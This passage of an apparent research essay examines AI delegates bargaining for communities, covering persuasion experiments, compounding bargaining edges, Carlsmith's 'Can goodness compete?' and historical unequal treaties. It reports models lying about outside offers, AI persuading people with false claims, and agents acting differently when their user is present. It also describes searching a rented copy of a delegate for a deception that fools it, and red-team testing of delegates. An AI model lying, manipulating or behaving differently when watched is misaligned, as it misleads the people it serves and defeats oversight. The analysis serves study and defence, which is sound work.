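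Players sent the Adviser's proposed trades unchanged only about 71% of the time. They edited or ignored the rest, which filtered out large, complicated trades that would have helped both sides. Letting a person rework an AI's drafts can therefore leave both sides worse off, even when nobody is cheating.

The Delegate's gains didn't all go to its principals. In games where it was available, players who never used it to make proposals each captured 21.8% of the possible group gain, while those who did captured 20.1%. Players without any AI had averaged 17.9%. People chose whether to use the Delegate, so comparing users with non-users isn't a fair test. But its accepted proposals tended to give the recipient more and the proposer slightly less than other trades did. That would be fine among friends but would hurt the proposer when rivals are dividing a fixed stock of resources.

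### A person facing a persuasive AI

Even if human and AI delegates negotiated equally well, an AI counterparty might find the human easier to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how far AI systems and people could change participants' minds about British policy. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a typed conversation of about 14 minutes.

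The strongest human group was 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved listeners 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved listeners 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In a separate test, listeners could donate a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

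The advantage seems to come mostly from volume. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. False claims persuaded listeners about as well as true ones, and listeners could barely tell which persuaders were making things up.

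A human delegate could insist on short messages with time between them. This would remove the AI's advantage over human persuaders, but the AI would still be about as persuasive as a champion debater.

Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test negotiation, and their listeners were members of the public with little at stake. A professional negotiator expects the other side to be biased and can check its claims. The persuasive effect also faded, from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 when the researchers asked again, typically ten months later. The study had only human listeners, so it can't show whether an AI delegate would have resisted better.

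Forethought's race for 10,000 units can be used to estimate roughly how much a negotiator might lose to persuasion. Suppose the odds are even, but an AI counterparty convinces a human negotiator that his side has only a 37% chance of winning. That 13-point shift is about the size of the AI's average effect on opinions, although a point on an opinion scale isn't a percentage point of probability. If the two sides give each other their minimums and split the rest, he accepts about 4,850 units instead of 5,000. A second shift of the same size reduces this to about 4,460, and a third to about 3,190. In this example, a single conversation does little damage, but a long series could do a lot if the effects add up, which Hackenburg and colleagues say still needs study.

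### What a copy makes possible

A counterparty may be able to practise on an exact copy of an AI delegate. It can't do that with a human diplomat, though it can study her speeches and past deals.

Suppose one false story in a thousand would fool a given negotiator. Against a person, the counterparty can try only a few stories before it loses credibility. If it can rent the model behind an AI delegate, it can privately test 5,000 stories and have a better than 99% chance of finding one that works. It can then tell only that story in the real talks.

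This works only if the copy behaves like the delegate, so a principal can guard against it by keeping its instructions secret, training a private version of the model, or choosing the model at the last minute. Practice also doesn't always help much. When Hackenburg and colleagues let 43 debaters spend eight hours with the AI that had beaten them, the debaters improved by only one point, which could be chance. But they were learning to persuade other people, not searching for the AI's weaknesses, and they had to practise by hand, whereas an automated search could run day and night.

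A principal can also test an AI delegate before the talks by attacking it. If 3,000 attacks all fail, the principal can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 attacks of that kind would work. If a diplomat has succeeded in all 30 of her past negotiations, the principal can only be 95% confident that she fails less than about 10% of the time. When an AI delegate does fail, the principal can read the log, find the message that fooled it, and replay the talks from that point with a different model.

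These tests cover only attacks that somebody thought to try, and their results apply to the real talks only if the delegate behaves the same way there. It may not if agents change their behaviour when their user is present, as the title of *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* indicates.

An AI delegate also doesn't tire. This may matter less than it seems in ordinary talks, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that people became no less persuasive over several conversations in a row. In *Choose Your Agent*, players who reported more mental effort earned slightly less, but perhaps only because those who found the game hard also played it badly. Neither study involved anything like Hácha's all-night negotiation.

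A human negotiator has a career to protect, which an AI lacks. A diplomat who gives away a province may never get another post, so she has strong reasons to be careful. An AI's developer has a reputation, but one bad settlement among millions of transactions might not damage it much. Fear of getting caught may also help keep people honest. In *LLM Rationalis?*, people falsely claimed to have a better alternative offer 3% of the time, while the two worst models did so 5% and 7% of the time. But career pressure can also lead to bad agreements, as when a leader who has promised voters a treaty signs a bad one to avoid returning without one.

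### Many principals with the same weakness

Different diplomats make different mistakes, but thousands of principals could send the same AI model. Suppose 100 communities each hold an equal share of the future and send a delegate to bargain over it. A delegate that fails loses its community's entire share. Each human delegate has a 5% chance of failing, independently of the others. Each AI delegate has only a 2% chance, but they all run on one model, so a trick that works on one works on all of them.

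| | Human delegates | AI delegates on one model |
|---|---|---|
| Each community's chance of losing | 5% | 2% |
| Average number that lose | 5 | 2 |
| Chance that 20 or more lose | Under one in a million | 2% |

A community that considers only its own risk should send the AI. But if every community does, there is a 2% chance that they all lose their shares to whoever found the trick. With human delegates, about 95 communities would usually keep their shares and could help the others.

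Real AI delegates wouldn't be perfectly alike, though they do share habits. In the supply-contract experiments, Liang and Xu found that the company behind a model was a more reliable predictor of which side would gain than the model's capability tier. This is some evidence that models from the same company bargain alike, but it doesn't show that the same lie would fool them all.

Human delegates wouldn't be fully independent of one another either. Anchoring affects most people. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI was clearly more persuasive than people on all ten policy issues and in 45 of the 49 groups of listeners they examined. If one counterparty used the same persuasive AI on 100 human diplomats, many might give way for the same reason.

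A shop that restocks every week should compare human and AI negotiators by their average loss, and the best AI negotiators already seem to match trained people on that measure. A principal making one permanent settlement should care more about the worst-case loss. The experiments with people provide little evidence about worst-case loss, because they measured average results and none tested both kinds of negotiator against a determined adversary.

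Anyone designing a settlement for many communities should care most about how correlated their losses would be. In the example, the human delegates lose more than twice as much on average, but they almost never all lose everything at once. Communities might therefore be safer as a group if they used a mixture of people and unrelated models than if they all chose the model with the best average result.

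## What a lasting bargaining disadvantage would do to shares of the future

A community may get slightly less than its rival in every deal even if its delegate never falls for a disastrous trick. Suppose two communities start out equal, and in every deal one gets 55 of each 100 units of surplus and the other gets 45. This 10-unit gap is small compared with the gap of about 25 units that Liang and Xu found between two flagship sellers. How uneven the future becomes depends mostly on what happens to the gains.

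### One split, many deals or a changing leader

If the communities bargain only once, over a fixed stock of resources, the loser gets 45% instead of 50%. This loss of 5 percentage points, a tenth of an even share, is permanent but does not grow.

If they make many deals and reinvest their gains, the better bargainer's wealth grows by 5.5% each round and the other's by 4.5%. After n rounds, the better bargainer is (1.055/1.045)ⁿ times as rich as the other. Its lead is less than 1% after one round, but the ratio doubles about every 73 rounds.

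| Rounds | Ratio of wealth | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 52/48 |
| 100 | 2.6 | 72/28 |
| 200 | 6.7 | 87/13 |
| 500 | 117 | 99/1 |

A 60/40 edge would produce the same results in half as many rounds.

The edge might also switch between the communities. If a coin toss decides who has it each round, most of the gains cancel out. After 500 rounds, the richer community is typically about 1.2 times as rich as the other (one standard deviation from equality), or a split of roughly 55/45. In about 19 cases out of 20, the richer community holds no more than 60% of their combined wealth.

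But a community can pull ahead without winning every round. If it has the edge in 300 of the 500 rounds and its rival has it in the other 200, the rival's wins cancel 200 of its own. The remaining 100 leave it 2.6 times as rich, as 100 straight rounds with the edge would.

### When a small edge stays small

Without reinvestment, the shares can't become more unequal than the deals. Suppose each community starts with 100 units and stores its gains, which are 5.5 units a round for one and 4.5 for the other. After 500 rounds they have 2,850 and 2,350, a split of 54.8 to 45.2. The better bargainer's share of the total approaches 55%, which is its share of each round's gains.

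Reinvestment alone doesn't change this. Suppose the two communities trade only with each other, and each round of trade creates a surplus worth 10% of the poorer one's wealth, because that wealth limits how much they can trade. The richer community gets 55% of the surplus, the poorer one gets 45%, and both reinvest all of it. The poorer community then grows by 4.5% a round. The richer one gains 5.5% of the poorer one's wealth, which is a shrinking fraction of its own as it pulls ahead. Its share of their combined wealth therefore levels off at 55%.

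A 99/1 split therefore requires each community's gains to grow in proportion to its own wealth. That could happen if each trades with many others, so that the richer one can always find more business. It could also happen if they use their wealth to claim star systems, as long as unclaimed ones remain.

The growth also has to last. Over the 500 rounds in the table, total wealth grows about 200-billion-fold. If it could grow only a hundredfold, the process would stop after about 92 rounds, with shares of 71/29. A billionfold limit would allow about 400 rounds and shares of 98/2. Forethought's billionfold estimate for the solar system's energy suggests that this much growth may be possible. But the bargaining advantage would affect only growth that comes from bargaining. A community that got rich by building better solar collectors might owe none of that wealth to its delegate's bargaining.

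### Why a weak bargainer might want a permanent split

A lasting bargaining disadvantage complicates the case for keeping deals reversible. A community that accepts the smaller share of a permanent 55/45 division loses only 5 percentage points compared with an even split. If it instead avoids permanent deals and keeps trading at a disadvantage, its share could fall to 28% after 100 rounds and to under 1% after 500.

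The community's share will fall to 45% after about 21 rounds. If the community expects to find and fix the fault in its delegate by then, it should hold off on the permanent split. If it expects the repair to take longer, the permanent split is better for it, even though it is unfair. This assumes that both sides grow equally fast after the repair, so the community keeps its remaining share but doesn't recover what it lost.

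Deals that are each reversible can add up to an irreversible result. The shop that gave away 40 units a week could stop its losses by replacing its delegate. But if the supplier had used those units to buy up the shop's other suppliers, a new delegate would have come too late to restore the old terms.

### What a small share is worth

The loser in the 500-round example still grows 3.6 billion times wealthier, though it ends with about 9% of what it would have had if both communities had grown by 5% a round. Its share of their combined wealth falls from 50% to less than 1%. That fall matters less than its absolute wealth if wealth buys things that people can keep making, but more if the communities end up bidding against each other for a fixed number of galaxies.

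The harm from a small share also depends on what its owner wants. The table shows how much of an even split's value the loser would keep under three views of how value rises with resources. As in Forethought's great-power example, the total is 10,000 units, and a holding of 1 unit has a value of zero in the logarithmic column.

| Loser's share | Linear | Square root | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
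| 45% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 28% | 56% | 75% | 93% |
| 1% | 2% | 14% | 54% |

A community with logarithmic values should hardly care about getting 45% instead of 50% in a single bargain, which is as bad as a 1.2% risk of falling from an even share to 1 unit. More lopsided outcomes can still matter despite diminishing returns. Ending up with 1% is as bad as a 46% risk of that same fall.

A community with linear values loses value in proportion to the resources it gives up, so losing even five percentage points could be an enormous loss. MacAskill calls a future "mostly great" if it achieves at least half the value of the best feasible one, and "near-best" if it achieves at least 90%. Suppose a community thinks the best future would use every galaxy as the community prefers, and sees no value in what its rival does. An even split would be just enough for a mostly great future by the community's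 standards, but a 45% share would not. The community could never reach 90% by dividing territory with an equal rival, however well its delegate bargained.

Some communities don't need much. The environmentalists in Forethought's example could be content with far less than 1% of the galaxies if their share included the Earth. Their delegate should worry much more about losing the Earth than about the overall percentage.

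### What could make an edge last

A community that is ahead can stay ahead by spending its wealth on a better delegate, or on more testing and computing time for the one it has. The calculations so far left this out by keeping the advantage at a constant size. A community that is behind also has to notice that it is losing before it can respond, and people with the weaker agents in Anthropic's office market apparently did not notice.

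The delegate may not work it out either. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a test in which models repeatedly play a complex board game. As of July 2026, Epoch had seen little evidence that they learned from experience. A delegate with the same limitation might make the same mistake in its 500th deal as in its first unless somebody changed its instructions or replaced it.

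A party can also give up some gains now to strengthen its future bargaining position. *Recursive Bargaining with Endogenous Threats* (2016) models a long partnership, such as a job or a marriage, in which one partner can use outside offers to reopen past agreements. In each period, that partner chooses between creating more surplus now and giving some up for more bargaining power later. In the model, the other partner has no usable outside option, so it can't do the same. An AI delegate that looked only at the surplus from today's deal might mistake this strategy for generosity.

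### Changing the rules with a model nobody uses

An advantage could also come from the rules of the talks. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *The Poisoned Apple Effect*, studied this using a dataset of more than 580,000 decisions by 13 language models in games about dividing money, trading and persuasion. They imagined a regulator setting the rules for two parties, Alice and Bob. The rules cover whether the parties know each other's position, whether they can exchange messages, and how long the game lasts. Each party then picks the model that will bargain best for it under those rules.

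In the main example, Alice and Bob can choose among four models, and the regulator wants their payoffs to be as equal as possible. It picks rules under which Alice earns 0.49 and Bob 0.50. Alice then releases a fifth model, which Bob can also use. Under the old rules, she would switch to the new model and the fairness score would fall from 1.00 to 0.976, so the regulator adopts rules that score 0.990 instead. Nobody uses the new model under those rules, but Alice now earns 0.52 and Bob 0.46.

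Bob loses because of a model that never bargains with him, and the regulator has done what it set out to do. The new payoffs split about 53/47. If a gap of that size compounded like the 55/45 edge, the shares would be about 95/5 after 500 rounds.

Shapira and colleagues ran more than 50,000 simulations of this kind. In about a third of the cases where an extra model helped one party and hurt the other, neither party used it. Nobody in the simulations chose a model in order to gain from releasing it, so this figure doesn't show how often the trick would work. The regulator also doesn't consider banning the new model or ask why Alice released it. But ignoring a release isn't safe either, because when the regulator kept the old rules, its chosen measure, whether fairness or total gains, got worse in roughly 40% of cases.

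An advantage gained by changing the bargaining rules could outlast any lead in AI, because it remains until somebody changes the rules again. A permanent settlement might also lock in the rules for future bargaining.

### How often the lead changes hands

The best evidence against a permanent advantage is how quickly AI models overtake one another. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Seventeen models then took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. Some of these changes in the lead were small enough to be measurement error.

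These leads are for individual models, and companies have stayed ahead for longer. OpenAI's models held five of the six longest leads. Its o1-mini led for 96 days, and then its o1 led for another 98, so the company was ahead for more than six months. Epoch also counts a lead from the day of release, so its figures leave out any time a developer spends using a better model privately.

A seven-week lead may be long for AI delegates. If two communities made one major deal a year, the lead could switch sides several times between deals, and the coin-toss model would fairly describe their bargaining. If they made a deal every day, a typical lead would cover about 50 deals. If a coin toss decided which side had the edge for each 50-deal stretch, the typical ratio between their shares after 500 deals would be about 4.5 (an 82/18 split), compared with 1.2 if the edge could change after every deal.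 This assumes that a daily deal is as large, relative to each side's wealth, as a yearly one, which only an extraordinary economic boom would allow.

Access to good models is also fairly wide. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months, which matters if one side tries to hack the other's delegate. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, argues that the real gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest.

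A short lag limits the size of a bargaining advantage, but a community that is always four months behind never holds that advantage, so its position resembles the compounding model more than the coin toss. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, with Chinese models an average of seven months behind and never less than four. If the United States and China each used their best domestic model, changes in which American model leads would not help China. However, Epoch AI's index measures general capability, and a model that scores higher may not bargain better.

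Most principals can rent the leading model, whoever built it, which removes the part of the gap that comes from using a weaker model. They can also stop dealing with a counterparty that keeps out-bargaining them. This works well for a shop with many suppliers, but it does little for a community whose delegate is weaker than everyone else's, or for two great powers that can divide space only with each other.

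### Bargaining badly on principle

A better model might not help a community that bargains badly because of its values. The community may refuse to lie about the worst deal it would accept, hide relevant facts or make threats. If its opponents are willing to do these things, it will stay at a disadvantage for as long as both sides keep their values.

In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (Carlsmith, 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith starts from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's *strategy-stealing assumption*. It holds that good values carry no built-in competitive disadvantage, because people who hold them can copy whatever strategies work for others. For example, a utilitarian and an AI that wants only paperclips could gather resources in exactly the same way and differ only in what they made with them.

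Carlsmith thinks the assumption may well be false. Good agents may be unwilling to lie or cheat, or the most competitive strategy may involve suffering that they can't accept. They may need to protect fragile human bodies, or spend resources to keep their values from drifting. Some values may also be easier to persuade people to adopt than others. An agent might gain an advantage by never considering whether it is doing harm.

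He worries most about agents that value growth for its own sake and would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly faster. Fair bargaining wouldn't protect anyone from them. Suppose two communities split every surplus evenly, and each could grow by 5% a round. One reinvests everything, while the other spends a tenth of its gains on art, leisure and care for the weak, and so grows by 4.5%. After 500 rounds, the first community has 92% of the total.

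Scruples can also be an advantage. Carlsmith has said that who wins a competition depends on the setting, since a shark beats a gorilla in the water and loses to it on land. Honesty plausibly helps in moral trade, which depends on counterfactual trust, meaning trust in what the other side says it would have done without the deal. Suppose a dishonest community grows by 5.5% when it makes a deal and an honest one by 4.5%. If others refuse to deal with the dishonest one more than about 18% of the time, the honest one grows faster. This advantage depends on others finding out who is lying.

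Reputation helps a community less if it won't make threats, because others can still threaten it. An honest reputation would not have protected the landowner when the developer threatened to dam the stream. One response is to change how the parties work out a fair division. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, the pseudonymous writer Diffractor looks for bargaining rules that give less weight to what each side could do to hurt the other if talks failed. A rule that ignored the dam would bring the landowner's share under an even split back up from 175 to 250. Diffractor calls the problem open, and a party with a strong threat would have little reason to accept such a rule.

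Carlsmith's answer is to restrict the competition, for instance by banning the creation of agents that value only growth, or by limiting military build-ups and the settlement of space. He finds this frightening, because the powers needed to impose such restrictions could also produce tyranny or stagnation. A commenter replying to him on the Effective Altruism Forum guessed that leaving agents that value only growth entirely unchecked would lose about 20% of the expected value of the future. The commenter thought serious precautions would be necessary if attackers in space had an advantage over defenders.

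The link between values and bargaining strength also affects how an outsider should judge a lopsided future. Suppose someone thinks two communities are equally likely to have the right values. If value is linear in resources, an even split and a 99/1 split both give half the possible value in expectation, but the 99/1 split is riskier. If value grows with the square root of resources, the 99/1 split is about 23% worse in expectation than the even split, because the losing community would have gained a lot from a slightly larger share.

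But if scruples make a community lose, the winner is less likely to have the right values. If the loser has a 70% chance of being right, an even split still gives half the possible value, while the 99/1 split in the winner's favor gives about 30% on average.

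## What land cessions and unequal treaties show about bad settlements

Weaker parties have often signed lasting settlements over land and law that their descendants regretted. Four well-known cases are the Treaty of Waitangi in New Zealand, the Treaty of New Echota in the United States, the Treaty of Nanjing in China and Russia's sale of state industry in the 1990s. They are well known partly because they went so badly, so they can't be used to estimate how often lasting settlements fail. They are still evidence of how such settlements fail and how long the losing side waits for redress.

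### A treaty in two languages

In 1839 Britain sent Captain William Hobson to New Zealand to obtain Māori consent to a British government. His side drafted a treaty in English, and the missionary Henry Williams translated it into Māori. On 5 February 1840 they read the Māori text aloud to the assembled *rangatira* (chiefs) and explained it. Between 43 and 46 of them signed at Waitangi the next day, and more than 500 Māori had signed by the end of the year. Only 39 signed a sheet with the English text.

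The Waitangi Tribunal's *Signing of te Tiriti*, a guide from the commission that investigates Māori claims against the Crown, compares the treaty's English and Māori texts. The chiefs ceded sovereignty in the English text, but in the Māori text they gave the Queen *kawanatanga*, or governance, a word they knew from the Bible, where it described the position of men like Pontius Pilate. The English text guaranteed them possession of their lands, forests and fisheries, while the Māori text promised to uphold their *rangatiratanga*, or chiefly authority. The English text also gave the Crown the exclusive right to buy Māori land. According to NZHistory, a government history site, some Māori and some British people later said they had understood this as only a right of first refusal.

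A chief could therefore sign honestly believing that the governor would control unruly British settlers while the chief went on ruling his own people. The Waitangi Tribunal's *Treaty Signatories Did Not Cede Sovereignty in February 1840* (2014) concluded that this is what the first signatories agreed to. Britain wanted sovereignty but did not tell them, and several chiefs had asked for assurances that the governor would be their equal. The Tribunal held that because Britain had drafted and explained the treaty, it had to make its aims clear. The report's conclusion reversed the Tribunal's earlier statements, as the NZ Herald notes, and left open how the Crown acquired the sovereignty it has today.

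Some people blame the mistranslation on haste and amateur drafting, while others think Hobson and his advisers did it deliberately. Williams spent much of the night before the signing discussing the treaty with the chiefs, so NZHistory suggests that his spoken explanation may have mattered more than the wording. If so, a perfect translation might not have been enough. The missionary William Colenso feared that Māori did not understand what they were signing, according to the national museum, Te Papa. He told Hobson this just before the signing, but Hobson went ahead.

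Each chief could approve the treaty only for his own people. In May 1840, while agents were still collecting signatures, Hobson proclaimed British sovereignty over the whole country. Te Wherowhero, the leading chief of Waikato, never signed. Colonial troops invaded Waikato in 1863, and the government confiscated about 1.2 million acres.

### Signatories who spoke for a minority

The men who signed for the Cherokee understood the terms but had no authority to accept them. By 1835 Georgia had abolished the Cherokee government within its borders and distributed Cherokee land to white settlers by lottery. A Cherokee minority led by Major Ridge, his son John Ridge and Elias Boudinot believed that they could not avoid removal and should bargain for the best terms available. Principal Chief John Ross and most Cherokees disagreed.

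In October 1835 the Cherokee council rejected a removal treaty. President Andrew Jackson's envoy then called a meeting at New Echota, and US officials announced that they would count absence as consent. Between 100 and 500 men came from a nation of about 16,000, none of them supporters of Ross. A committee of twenty agreed to give up all Cherokee land east of the Mississippi for $5 million and land in what is now Oklahoma.

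The deal became worse after they approved it, because Jackson struck out a clause that would have let any Cherokee who wished to stay keep 160 acres and become a citizen of the state.

The US Senate could have stopped the treaty. In 1834 it had rejected a similar one because that treaty lacked general Cherokee support. But in May 1836 it approved the Treaty of New Echota by one vote more than the required two-thirds, despite protests from the Cherokee National Council. Ratification protects a principal when the principal does the ratifying, but here the Senate represented the buyer. In 1838 Ross brought Congress a petition with almost 16,000 signatures, but President Martin Van Buren sent the army to remove the Cherokee by force. Perhaps 4,000 people died, though estimates vary widely.

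Ten years earlier, the Muscogee had got such a treaty cancelled but still lost their land in Georgia. A small group of chiefs had sold it without authority in 1825. President John Quincy Adams agreed to replace the treaty, and in 1826 the Muscogee national leadership signed a new one that declared the first void. This restored the nation's right to negotiate for itself, but Georgia still wanted the land, so the new treaty gave up nearly all of it. The Muscogee ceded the rest in 1827.

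### Clauses that reached further than they seemed to

The Treaty of Nanjing ended the First Opium War in August 1842, with British warships lying off the city. Officials of China's Qing dynasty agreed to cede Hong Kong, open five ports and pay 21 million silver dollars, and the emperor approved. Both sides understood that China accepted these terms because it had lost the war.

The agreements that followed in 1843 contained two less conspicuous concessions. British officials would try British subjects accused of crimes in China, an arrangement known as *extraterritoriality*. Under a *most-favoured-nation* clause, Britain would also receive any privilege that China later granted to another country. China did not get the same rights in Britain.

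Neither concession would have looked very strange to the Qing negotiators. In 1835 their government had let the Central Asian khanate of Kokand post officials in western China with authority over Kokand's merchants there. Letting British consuls deal with drunken British sailors could save Chinese magistrates trouble, and treating all foreigners alike fitted the court's view of imperial benevolence. The negotiators may have judged both clauses sensibly by the standards they knew, though historians often say they underrated them.

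The second clause changed all of China's later bargains. Suppose China could gain 10 from one country by granting it a privilege that loses China 3, for a net gain of 7. If nine other countries hold most-favoured-nation rights, they get the privilege too, so the loss rises to 30 and China ends up 20 worse off. As more countries get the clause, China has fewer separate deals worth making.

Most-favored-nation clauses let countries claim terms from each other's treaties with China. The United States signed a treaty with China in 1844 that allowed for revision after twelve years. The Treaty of Nanjing had no such provision, but in 1854 Britain claimed the same right and demanded to renegotiate. China refused, and the dispute helped lead to the Second Opium War. The privileges were later harder to remove because the foreign powers wanted equal treatment. In 1928 several countries, including Belgium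 and Italy, agreed to give up extraterritoriality, but only once other powers did too.

An AI delegate checking the 1843 agreement one clause at a time might have made the same mistake. The clause did China almost no harm when China accepted it, and the harm it eventually did depended on treaties that nobody had yet written.

### Claims that their owners could not value

Each Russian who owned a privatisation voucher decided whether to sell it, and most sellers had no one negotiating for them and no foreign text to misread. Parliament approved the privatisation programme, and President Boris Yeltsin created the vouchers by decree. From October 1992 the government distributed more than 140 million of them, each with a face value of 10,000 roubles. People could exchange them for company shares, put them into an investment fund or sell them for cash. Consumer prices rose about 26-fold during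 1992, so many people badly needed the cash.

To see why equal vouchers led to unequal results, suppose a voucher is worth 100 to a dealer who can pick good companies and wait for the shares to rise, but only 15 to a pensioner who can't tell one company from another and has to buy food. They can agree on a price of 20 without either of them lying, and both prefer this to no deal, but the dealer gains 80 and the pensioner gains 5.

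These sales don't fully explain Russia's extreme concentration of wealth, though Forethought treats it as their result. Managers and workers could buy 51% of many companies on favourable terms. In late 1995, after the vouchers had expired, the government also let a few banks acquire large state-owned stakes in major oil and metals companies cheaply, through auctions with little competition.

Some of the regret is also hindsight. Someone who exchanged a voucher for shares in the gas company Gazprom could have done very well, while someone who chose a failing factory or a fraudulent fund could have lost everything. Selling for cash was not necessarily unreasonable given what people knew in 1992. People who bought many vouchers could spread their risk and find out more about the companies, which a family with four vouchers could not do.

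### How much of the loss came from force

A better negotiator could not have prevented all of these losses. When the developer threatened to dam the landowner's stream, an even split of the new range gave her 175 rather than 250. If a poor delegate had then accepted 160, she would have lost 90 in total, 75 because of the threat and 15 because of the delegate.

Force explains most of what the Cherokee lost. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no authority over Cherokee territory, but Georgia ignored the ruling and Jackson did not enforce it. Ross had asked for $20 million for the land, so an authorised delegation might have obtained more money, or better conditions for the journey west, but it's hard to see how any delegation could have kept the land.

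China ceded Hong Kong and agreed to pay the indemnity because it had lost the war. Historians disagree about how much the other terms could have been improved by better negotiators. A delegate who understood those terms might have asked for an expiry date or for equal rights in Britain, but Britain could have refused, since its troops still occupied Chinese islands as security for the indemnity.

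In 1858 Japan signed treaties with clauses similar to China's, also under threat of force. It ended foreign jurisdiction in 1899, but China had to wait until 1943. The wording was too similar to explain most of the difference. Japan rebuilt its courts and army within a generation, while China went through civil wars and invasions. The comparison is imperfect because the foreign powers had more at stake in China, but it suggests that what a country could do after signing mattered more than how skilfully it had negotiated.

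Better negotiation could have mattered more at Waitangi. In early 1840 New Zealand had about 80,000 Māori and about 2,000 settlers, and Hobson had almost no soldiers. If the chiefs had understood the English text, they could have refused it or demanded different terms. But by the late 1850s settlers outnumbered Māori, and a clearer treaty might not have stopped the invasion of Waikato.

Nobody threatened the sellers in Russia, although poverty left them little time to wait. A trustworthy adviser could have told them which companies to choose, or helped them pool their vouchers. An honest and capable AI delegate would therefore have been most useful in Russia and at Waitangi. It would have been least useful against Georgia, because when one side can take what it wants, even a delegate that never falls for a trick will get a bad deal.

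### What the losers got back

New Zealand has gone furthest towards repair. Parliament created the Waitangi Tribunal in 1975 to examine current government actions, and in 1985 it let the Tribunal investigate breaches going back to 1840. In 1995 Waikato-Tainui, a group of Waikato tribes, received NZ$170 million in the first very large settlement over confiscated land. The NZ Herald reports that the Crown conceded the land was worth at least $12 billion, so the payment was about 1.4% of that. Ngāi Tahu, the main tribe of the South Island, also received $170 million, about 1.3% of its estimated loss of $13 billion.

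Both tribes signed when the government was trying to cap the total value of all settlements at $1 billion, a policy that Te Ara, the national encyclopedia, dates to 1994. Because tribes that held out might get better terms if the cap failed, each of the two obtained a clause guaranteeing it a fixed share of whatever the government eventually paid in total, 17% for Waikato-Tainui and 16.1% for Ngāi Tahu. The cap failed. According to Te Tari Whakatau's *Ngāi Tahu* (2025), a notice from the government's settlement office, Ngāi Tahu received three further payments between 2012 and 2022, totalling $345 million. That brings its total to $515 million, or about 4% of the estimated loss before adjusting for inflation. The clause tripled what the tribe received without anyone reopening the original bargain, although the two sides have argued over how to calculate the total.

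Te Tai's *What are Treaty settlements and why are they needed?* reports that by January 2023 Parliament had passed 86 settlements into law, worth $2.6 billion altogether. Other groups are still waiting. Many of the first chiefs to sign at Waitangi came from the northern tribe of Ngāpuhi, but Te Tari Whakatau's *12-Month Progress Report* (2026) shows that a Ngāpuhi group signed terms of negotiation only in December 2025, 185 years later.

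The process also depends on the goodwill of the side that won. The Northland Age notes that the government does not have to act on Tribunal findings. Te Ao Māori News' *Government rejects Tribunal call to halt Treaty Clause Review* (2026) reports that ministers went ahead with changes to Treaty protections after the Tribunal found that the way they had developed them was a breach. Te Ao Māori News' *ACT policy promises to end Waitangi Tribunal’s contemporary powers* (2026) reports that the ACT party would abolish the Tribunal once it finishes the remaining historical claims. Te Pāti Māori, a party that represents Māori interests, would instead make the Tribunal's recommendations binding.

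The Cherokee later recovered some money, but not their land in Georgia. The US government had charged part of the cost of their removal to the fund it owed them for their land. In 1906 the Supreme Court ordered the government to repay about $1.1 million with simple interest from 1838, for a total of roughly $5 million. With interest compounded annually at 5%, the original sum would have grown to about $31 million over those 68 years.

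In 1946 Congress set up the Indian Claims Commission to hear old claims by Native American tribes against the United States. A tribe could challenge a treaty on unusually broad grounds: fraud, duress, mistake, an unconscionably low price, or the government's failure to deal with it fairly and honourably. But the Commission could award only money, and it had awarded more than $800 million by the time it closed in 1978. It valued land as of the date the tribe lost it and usually added no interest. A tribe that lost land worth $1 million in 1840 and won its case in 1960 might therefore receive $1 million, minus deductions for past federal spending on the tribe. At 3% annual interest, $1 million would have grown to about $35 million over that period.

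Some tribes refused money for land they had lost because they wanted the land itself. The United States took the Black Hills in 1877 under an agreement that about 10% of adult Sioux men had signed, although an earlier treaty required three-quarters. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million, including interest. The Sioux refused it, and the untouched fund has since grown to more than $1 billion. Taos Pueblo in New Mexico refused compensation for Blue Lake, which it holds sacred, and Congress returned the lake in 1970. Congress could do this because the lake still existed and lay in a national forest that the government owned.

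China regained its jurisdiction in January 1943, when Britain and the United States signed treaties giving up extraterritoriality. Both wanted to strengthen an ally in the war against Japan, and Japan already occupied most of the ports where the privilege had mattered. China did not regain Hong Kong until 1997. The Treaty of Nanjing had given Britain Hong Kong Island permanently, but Britain held most of the colony's territory on a 99-year lease signed in 1898. The rest could hardly function without the leased land, so Britain gave up the island too when the lease ended.

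Russians who had sold their vouchers had no comparable remedy. The state later took back control of some large oil companies but kept them for itself.

Every recovery in the other three cases came because the winning side changed. Voters elected different governments, judges took old promises seriously, or a war made the loser useful as an ally. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe a kind of constitution, enforced by incorruptible AI systems, that would be designed to prevent such changes. If a settlement like that were unfair, its losers might not get back even 1% of what they lost after 155 years.

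### When the law will undo a bad treaty

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which took effect in 1980, lets a state challenge its consent to a treaty on the grounds of error, fraud, corruption or coercion. All these grounds are narrow.

| Ground | What a state must show | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Error | It relied on a mistaken fact that was essential to its consent | It must not have contributed to the mistake or had reason to notice it |
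| Fraud | Another negotiating state deceived it into agreeing | It loses the claim if it learns of the fraud and accepts the treaty anyway |
| Corruption | Another negotiating state bribed its representative, directly or indirectly | The same |
| Coercion of a representative | Someone used threats or other acts against the representative personally | Pressure on the country as a whole does not count here |
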